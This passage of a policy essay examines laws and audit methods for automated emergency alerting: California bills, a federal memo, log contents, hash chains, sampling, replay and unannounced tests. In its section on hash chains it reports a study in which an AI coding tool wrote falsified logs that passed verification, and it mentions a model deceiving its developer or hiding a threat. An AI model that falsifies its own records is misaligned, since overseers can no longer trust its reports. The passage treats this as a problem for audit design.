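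This was a stronger check than anything in SB 833, because a separate body would set the standard and could see the evidence. It might have applied to the first stage of some fire warnings, since utilities use AI cameras that notify emergency staff of possible fires, but it would not have covered the evacuation orders that followed.

Labor unions sponsored the bill, partly to protect utility workers' jobs. The California Chamber of Commerce argued that the bill's definition of AI was broad enough to include control systems that utilities had used for decades. Other opponents doubted that the commission had the expertise to regulate AI. A group of publicly owned utilities complained that its members would need a policy even if they used no AI.

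SB 1011 did not get as far as SB 833. McNerney had it moved to the inactive file on 28 May 2026, before the full Senate had voted on it (LegiScan, *CA SB1011*, 2026). The reason is unclear.

### What the rules in force provide

Two California laws and one federal memorandum partly overlap with the failed bill, but none of them would let an outsider see what an alerting system decided in a particular case.

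| Rule | Status | Whom it binds | What outsiders could learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 833 | Failed | California state agencies | Possibly a yearly summary of each agency's assessment |
| SB 1011 | Inactive | California gas and electric utilities | The regulator could request records |
| SB 53 | Law | Developers of the largest AI models | Anonymized information on serious incidents, from 2027 |
| SB 896 | Law | Mainly Cal OES and the Department of Technology | Legislators receive a summary of general risks |
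| M-25-21 | In force | Federal agencies | Which high-impact AI systems agencies use, and which rules they have waived |

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires developers of AI models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations to report a "critical safety incident" to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Large developers face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. A county or vendor that builds an alerting system on such a model has no duty to report under the law.

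The developer might not have one either. Suppose the model hides a rising river from a county's duty officer and two people drown. SB 53 counts deception as an incident only if the model deceives its *developer* to get around the developer's controls and this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A death also counts if it results from "loss of control" of the model, but the law does not define the phrase. Harm to more than 50 people in one incident could count if the model had evaded the control of its developer or user. A missed warning caused by a bad threshold would meet none of these tests, however many people died.

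SB 53's incident reports are exempt from public-records law. CalMatters (2025) reported that officials may share them with legislators and the governor, perhaps with trade secrets removed. Cal OES's first anonymized report is due on 1 January 2027. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, so Congress could end even this reporting. Federal preemption of rules for AI companies would probably have affected SB 833 less, because that bill governed how California's own agencies used AI.

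SB 896 (2024) covers threats that generative AI poses to infrastructure in general. Public.law's *Government Code section 11549.65* (2025) says Cal OES must analyze these threats "as appropriate", give the analysis to the governor and send legislators a high-level summary each year. The analysis might warn that a chatbot could write a false evacuation message, but the law does not require Cal OES to examine messages that agencies have sent.

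The closest federal counterpart to SB 833 is *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), or M-25-21 for short, a memorandum from the director of the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB). It presumes that AI is "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for decisions in safety-critical functions of emergency services. Agencies had until April 2026 to document that they test such systems before deploying them, assess their likely effects, monitor them, train the staff who use them and provide suitable human oversight. A reviewer who did not help develop the system must examine the assessment, but that reviewer works for the same agency.

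If the National Weather Service relied on an AI model to set tsunami alert levels, these rules would probably apply. They would probably not cover ShakeAlert, even though a federal agency runs it, because the memorandum excludes software that follows only rules written by people. They also exclude national security systems, which would presumably include missile warning.

The memorandum does not require a person to approve each action. It allows for automated safety mechanisms that may have to act at once, but the agency must still decide who is accountable for them. It also handles exceptions better than SB 833. To waive a requirement, an agency's chief AI officer must justify the decision in writing, report it to OMB within 30 days and certify each year that the waiver is still valid. The agency must normally publish a summary. California's legislature could easily have added this procedure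 to SB 833's "substantially disruptive" exception.

Agencies must also publish a yearly inventory of their AI uses, with some exceptions. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) requires them to report each high-impact use individually. A resident could therefore learn from the inventory that a federal warning system uses AI, but not what the system computed before a particular flood.

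M-25-21 identifies the problem of missed alerts more clearly than SB 833 did. Its list of risks includes AI that "silently declines to take an action". But its minimum practices do not explicitly require agencies to log such decisions, and it gives the public no right to see any such log.

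## What an audit law for automated alerting would need

An audit law for automated alerting would need to require agencies to keep logs of their software's decisions not to warn, along with review by someone outside the operator, and disclosure. Some of this already exists in statutes, bills and research proposals. The rest is an inference from the incidents since 1979, and no legislature appears to have considered all three requirements together.

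### What the log should hold

Where the EU AI Act leaves most of a log's contents to the vendor, a law on alerting could list the entries itself.

Approvals are the hardest log entries to get right. In *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, Zhao (2026) notes that AI software often records its own approvals, so a logged click shows only that something happened on a screen. Zhao wants a separate system to record who approved an action and its exact content. If the log in Los Angeles had tied the staff's approval to the map, a simple comparison would have exposed the countywide error.

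| Log entry | What an auditor could learn | Existing or inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor data as the system received them | Whether the sensor, the link or the software failed | Inferred |
| Estimated risk, and the confidence in it | How close the system came to warning | Inferred |
| Alert threshold and software version | Whether anyone had changed the settings | Version: in the deleted part of California's SB 833. Threshold: inferred |
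| Exercise or live status | Whether a drill escaped, or someone relabeled a real event | Inferred |
| Approvals, with the exact text and area | Whether the approved message is the one that went out | Proposed by Zhao for AI agents in general |
| Message and time sent | What the operator told people, and when | Probably required by the EU Act, for high-risk systems |
| Delivery on each channel | When phones, sirens and broadcasters received it | Inferred |
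| Cancellation and correction | How long people went on believing a false alert | Inferred |
| Every decision not to warn | Missed alerts, and possible concealment | Inferred |

Logging every decision not to warn takes little storage. A flood system that estimates the risk in 200 districts every minute makes about 105 million decisions a year. At 200 bytes each, they take up 21 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary memory card. Camera footage and seismic recordings are much bulkier, so operators would need permission to delete most of them. They should first check the period against outside records of floods or fires, because otherwise they will delete the data from the very events the software missed.

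Logging also does not delay a warning, because software can write the entry while the message is in transit. Human approval, by contrast, takes minutes, and the FCC cites an estimate that a digital signature would add 8.6 seconds to an older, audio-based broadcast alert, and probably the same again at each station that relays it.

For a small county, the main expense is staff time. The FCC estimated that its 2026 security rules would take each broadcaster ten hours a year, or about $1,000, but broadcasters had said the fuller plans it first proposed would cost thousands of dollars or more. A law could spare counties most of the work by requiring the vendor to build the log once for all its customers. The county would still have to keep the log and hand it over.

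New York's emergency agency suggested that the FCC consider logging and routine audits for phone alerts. The FCC declined to require them, partly because nobody has reported a successful attack on the phone system. That is a fair response to concerns about hacking, but it doesn't address mistakes like the one in Los Angeles.

### What a hash chain can prove

An official who controls a log can edit it after a disaster. Hash chains make such edits visible. A hash is a short string that a formula computes from a record, and changing one character of the record gives a completely different string. In a chain, each hash also covers the one before it. If *eₙ* is entry number *n* and *H* is the formula, then

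*hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, eₙ)*.

Suppose entry 5,000 shows a flood risk of 8% and no warning. Two people drown, and an official changes the 8% to 3%. That entry's hash changes, and so does every later hash. Anyone who kept a copy of a later hash can recompute the chain and see that their copy no longer matches.

The official can alter the log undetected if nobody outside kept a copy. The log in *BioFirewall* (2026), a system for screening genetic designs produced by AI agents, has this weakness. Someone who controls both the log and the checking software can rewrite the entries from any point onward and recompute the hash chain. Deleting the latest entries is even easier, because the remaining ones still form a valid chain. A second party therefore has to hold the latest hash and the number of entries.

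An operator could send both to the state auditor every hour, which would leave an official at most an hour to alter an entry unnoticed. The hash reveals practically nothing about the log's contents, so even a missile warning center could take part. Crosby and Wallach's *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* shows that checking can also require little data. Proving that one event is in a log of 80 million might take 800 megabytes with a simple chain, but takes 3 kilobytes with their tree-shaped version. They also stress that somebody has to check the log, because tampering can't be detected otherwise.

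None of this shows that an entry was true when the software wrote it, or that the software wrote an entry at all. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, gave an AI coding tool a hash chain over its own log and then made it write false logs. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the AI model, and in another 14 it invented a sentence. The chain passed verification all 28 times, but a second log, kept by a process outside the tool's control, exposed every falsehood.

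Comparison with the second log caught alterations more reliably than careful reading did. Three volunteers read each of 115 altered logs, and most of them noticed the alteration in only 37% of cases. In a later test with rules fixed in advance, comparison with the second log caught 64 of 66 alterations and wrongly flagged none of 84 unaltered logs. These were short programming tasks, so the rates may not carry over to emergency systems, but the reason for the result still applies, because a chain protects an entry only after someone has written it. Designers of such logs accept this limit. *AuditWeave* (2026) assumes that the software records events honestly, and *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) explicitly excludes completeness from its goals.

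Several organizations could keep a second log of an alerting system's activity. FEMA's gateway could keep every message it receives, and the agency that runs the river gauges could keep every reading it sends. If the gateway has four warnings and the operator's log has three, the operator's log is missing an entry. If the system fails to send a warning, however, the gateway receives nothing, so only records of the incoming data, such as the gauge readings, can reveal the omission.

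Even those records fail if the incoming data are false. Dai and colleagues built a case in which a tool sent the AI model the same false information that it wrote in its log, so the record of messages to the model contained it too. Only a record of what the computer had done revealed that the information was false. If someone tampers with a river gauge, the equivalent evidence is where the water went.

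### Why a random sample misses hidden threats

An auditor with a complete log still has to find the bad decisions in it. Suppose a system suppressed 50,000 detections in a year and was wrong about five of them. If the auditor checks 300 at random, the chance of including at least one of the five is

*1 − (1 − 5/50,000)³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.03*,

or about 3%. A 95% chance would require checking some 22,500 detections, nearly half of them all. The auditor would also have to recognize the mistake on seeing it.

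Random samples are good for measuring common faults. If the system is wrong about 5% of the detections it suppresses, 300 checks would find around 15 mistakes. For rare faults, it is better to check detections just below the alert threshold. Suppose there are only five mistakes, and four are among the 1,000 suppressed detections with the highest estimated risk. Checking 300 of those 1,000 at random gives about a 76% chance of finding at least one. This doesn't help if the software badly underestimated the threat, as Google's did in Turkey, or if somebody lowered the estimate to hide it.

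### Starting from what happened

Starting with the disasters is more reliable. If outside records show that 40 districts flooded last year, the auditor looks up those districts in the log and checks what the system did before each flood. A very low estimate would not hide a threat from the auditor, because the search does not depend on the estimate. California's State Auditor did much the same for the Los Angeles fires. The outside evidence could be gauge readings, satellite images, emergency calls or insurance claims, as long as the operator does not control it.

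The method misses threats that came close and then receded, and it fails where the outside record depends on the same broken sensors. It also needs a clear question, so Zhao would have the auditor and the operator agree on the claim, the records and the rule for deciding before anyone opens the log. An agency might claim that in 2027 every district that flooded got a phone alert at least 30 minutes before the water arrived. One late alert would disprove this, but proving it would take complete records for every flooded district. If some were missing, the verdict would be "undecidable".

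An operator with something to hide might therefore prefer to lose the log. Zhao recommends that auditors report a lost log as a separate failing. A law could add a fine large enough that an operator is never better off losing the log than handing it over.

### Replay

Replay shows what the software would have done with other settings, as Google's did after the Turkish earthquakes. Suppose an auditor reruns a year of data with an alert threshold of 8% instead of 10%, and the system issues 32 more warnings, two of them before real floods. Using the earlier figures of $2 million per warning and $100 million in preventable losses per flood, the change would cost $64 million and save $200 million. This comparison tests the operator's choice of threshold, which a count of false alerts cannot do.

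A fair replay needs the data as the system received them, the version of the software that ran that day, and its settings. Because vendors often keep their code private, a law could require them to deposit each version with a neutral holder, or to let the auditor run the replay on their premises without copying anything. This proposal is an inference, although the EU Act already lets authorities see source code as a last resort. A language model may respond differently to the same data each time, so the auditor should run the replay many times and report how often the system would have sent a warning.

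Replay cannot show what a duty officer would have done with the extra warnings. That takes a test with people in it.

### Unannounced tests

In an unannounced test, the auditor feeds data simulating a realistic flood into a copy of the system while officers who haven't been told the test date are on shift. If the system and its staff mishandle one emergency in ten, 12 monthly tests have about a 72% chance of exposing at least one failure.

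Hawaii's drill was unannounced too, so the safeguards matter more than the surprise. These would follow from the earlier accidents:

- The officers' terminals connect only to the copy, which has no link to any public channel. A second crew watches the live system.
- A supervisor in the room knows about the test and can end it. The stop control is outside the software, and someone has tried it beforehand, because the abort command failed in one of Anthropic's tests.
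- The test ends by itself if the live system detects a real hazard.
- The staff have a correction ready to send on every public channel.

A separate device could read the authenticated exercise code and block outgoing messages. The warning software would receive only ordinary data, so the code wouldn't reveal the test to it. But a forgotten block would also stop a real warning, so the block should expire after a fixed time and show on every screen in the live control room.

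### Deadlines

Existing deadlines are scattered, and the 24-hour deadline in the FCC (2021) rules applies to broadcasters but not to the agencies that write the alerts. An audit law could extend such deadlines to the operator and make them cover missed alerts too.

| Time allowed | What the operator or investigator discloses | Existing or inferred |
|---|---|---|
| At once | A correction on every channel that carried the false alert | Recommended by the FCC after Hawaii |
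| 24 hours | That a false or missed alert occurred, with its time and area | Existing for broadcasters' false alerts; otherwise inferred |
| 15 days | A first report to the outside reviewer, including incidents that hurt nobody | Existing in the EU for serious incidents; otherwise inferred |
| 90 days | A preliminary public account, with the estimate and the threshold | Deadline from a 2026 House bill; contents inferred |
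| One year | Full findings and the data behind them | From a 2023 Senate bill |

For a missed alert, the 24-hour reporting period could start when an outside record, such as a gauge reading above flood level, becomes available. If it started when the operator discovered the miss, an operator that never looked would never have to report. Early reports will contain mistakes, so the law should let operators correct them without penalty.

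### Labels for exercises

The FCC's labeling rules don't cover sirens or control-room simulations. A broader rule would require every message in an exercise to be labeled as an exercise at the beginning and end, and would ban the phrase "this is not a drill" from all exercises.

Before an exercise, the operator could also send the reviewer a hash of the plan, including its date and hours. The plan would stay secret, so the test could still be a surprise. If sirens sounded and the operator later called it a drill, the reviewer could check whether a plan had existed and so catch a real threat relabeled as an exercise. An operator could cheat by depositing a plan for every day of the year, so the reviewer should also count the plans that nobody carried out. No bill is known to contain this idea.

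### Secrecy that expires

Some records should stay secret for a time. A description of a weak point in a warning network would help an attacker, and a gunman who knew a detector's settings might evade it. Security is a poor reason to hide a flood system's settings, because publishing them does not make floods harder to detect. Fear of panic should not count as a reason for secrecy, because disaster research gives it little support.

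A workable rule might let an operator withhold a named item for 30 days. To keep it secret longer, the operator would have to show the full record to an outside reviewer, who could extend the secrecy by up to a year at a time. The operator would also have to announce immediately that it had withheld something, and state the grounds and the end date. Under this rule, keeping the false missile warning of May 1980 secret for 32 years would have required more than 30 approvals from outside the military.

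Thirty days would have been too long for the Fukushima forecasts, which were useful for only a few hours. For information about a present danger, the reviewer would have to be on call and decide within an hour or two. That is a lot to ask, and a reviewer who knows little about radiation might simply agree with the agency. But the agency would still have to state its reason while the danger lasted, and the 2011 memo shows how much can depend on whether such a statement exists.

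### Who could hold the powers

Each existing candidate has a weakness that the earlier cases exposed.

| Holder | Main advantage | Main weakness for alerting |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector general | Knows the agencies it covers and can start quickly | Its remit follows those agencies; Maryland's covered schools but apparently not the police |
| State auditor | Has legal access to local records, and the operator does not choose it | Slow, and may have no access to the vendor's logs |
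| Regulator | Has technical staff and can impose penalties | May be judging its own rules; the FCC mainly covers transmission |
| Court | Can compel evidence from operator and vendor alike | Acts only if someone sues, and a settlement can end the search |
| Standing investigator | Builds up expertise and needs no complaint to begin | Does not yet exist for public warnings |

The usual model for a standing investigator is the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency that investigates civil aviation accidents and serious accidents in other modes of transport. It can enter the site, inspect records and subpoena witnesses. Airlines and manufacturers take part as "parties" and lend engineers who know the equipment, but the board alone decides the probable cause.

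The NTSB cannot order anyone to change anything. Its influence comes from publishing findings that are hard to ignore. In July 2026 its chair, Jennifer Homendy, was urging Congress to end a months-long standoff over aviation safety measures (Shepardson, 2026, *NTSB chair urges Congress to pass aviation safety legislation*).

### The safety-board bills

According to Taxpayers for Common Sense, proposals for a similar board for disasters date to October 2020. The fullest recent version is the Senate's *Disaster Learning and Life Saving Act of 2023*, which would have created a National Disaster Safety Board with a budget rising from $25 million to $60 million a year. A narrower House bill, the *National Weather Safety Board Act* (2026), would create a board that closes after five years.

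| | Disaster board, Senate bill of 2023 | Weather board, House bill of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Hazards | Natural hazards, including wildfires and earthquakes | Storms, floods, tornadoes, winter weather, extreme cold and tsunamis |
| What starts a review | Normally ten deaths; the board could also vote to review near misses | A declared major disaster, ten deaths, 100 injuries or sudden mass casualties, then a vote within 14 days |
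| Whose conduct | Public bodies at every level, and private companies | Federal agencies only |
| Access to evidence | Subpoenas, and inspection of electronic records | Subpoenas, and a duty on the listed agencies to supply data |
| What it publishes | Findings and data within a year, unless the chair extends the deadline | Recommendations, and whether agencies adopted them |
| Status | Lapsed in January 2025 | In committee; lapses in January 2027 unless enacted |

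A companion House bill to the 2023 proposal did not get past a subcommittee, according to LegiScan's *National Disaster Safety Board Act of 2023*. PolicySoup's *H.R. 7848 (119th) Congressional Activities* lists no hearings on the weather board bill, which had one co-sponsor from each party according to AIP's *National Weather Safety Board Act*. The office of Congressman Eric Sorensen, the bill's sponsor, says the board would publish its findings. The bill requires the board to publish only its recommendations and what became of them. The board would also have to send the full report to congressional committees within 20 months.

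The 2023 bill would have given its board the better powers. The board could have inspected a vendor's logs, and federal agencies would have had 90 days to say whether they accepted each recommendation. A company that joined as a party and withheld information could have lost its party status. State, local and private bodies would not have had to respond to the recommendations.

But neither board was designed to investigate warnings. The 2023 bill excludes "technological" disasters, which result from human error or malfunctioning technology, although its board could have helped other agencies investigate them or taken the lead where no other agency had the authority. The board would have had a clear mandate if a flood killed ten people after software failed to warn them, but it might not have had one if ten people died on the roads while fleeing a flood that software had falsely reported.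 Hawaii's false missile alert, the false earthquake in Nevada and the Los Angeles fires would not have triggered a review by the weather board.

The 2023 bill also requires the board to keep its reviews "generalized" and not to "second-guess any relevant authorities". These limits may encourage cooperation, but a law on alerting would have to let the investigator examine individual decisions, such as a late evacuation order in west Altadena. It should also make a false or missed alert sufficient grounds for review, perhaps only when it affects a minimum number of people.

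A new board is probably not worth its cost for routine checks, which a state auditor could do for many small counties at once. A board makes more sense for the rare cases that involve several agencies and a vendor, because no existing body can easily collect all the records.

### Fear of lawsuits

Operators may object that anything they admit will be used against them in court. The NTSB's law partly addresses this by barring the use of the board's accident reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages. Victims can still sue, but they must prove their case from the underlying facts. The 2023 bill said that reviews were not meant to determine liability, but it did not include a similar ban on using them as evidence.

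Liability can also distort the warnings themselves. With the same flood figures as before, a warning is worth sending at any risk above 2%. Now suppose the operator expects to pay $3 million in penalties for every false alert and nothing for a missed one. In millions of dollars, it will warn only when

*100p > 2 + 3(1 − p)*,

which means a risk of almost 5%. The penalty has made the public less safe without anyone intending it. A penalty only for missed alerts would have the opposite effect, and send people out of their homes too often.

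A safer law would leave honest forecasting errors unpunished and penalize what the operator fully controls: missing logs, altered records, late disclosure, and thresholds with no written reason. Deliberate deception needs different treatment, because an official who hid a real flood should not escape prosecution by confessing to a safety board. But a witness who expects prosecution may refuse to talk. One compromise is to keep the investigator's interviews from prosecutors, who could still build a case from logs and messages obtained with a warrant.
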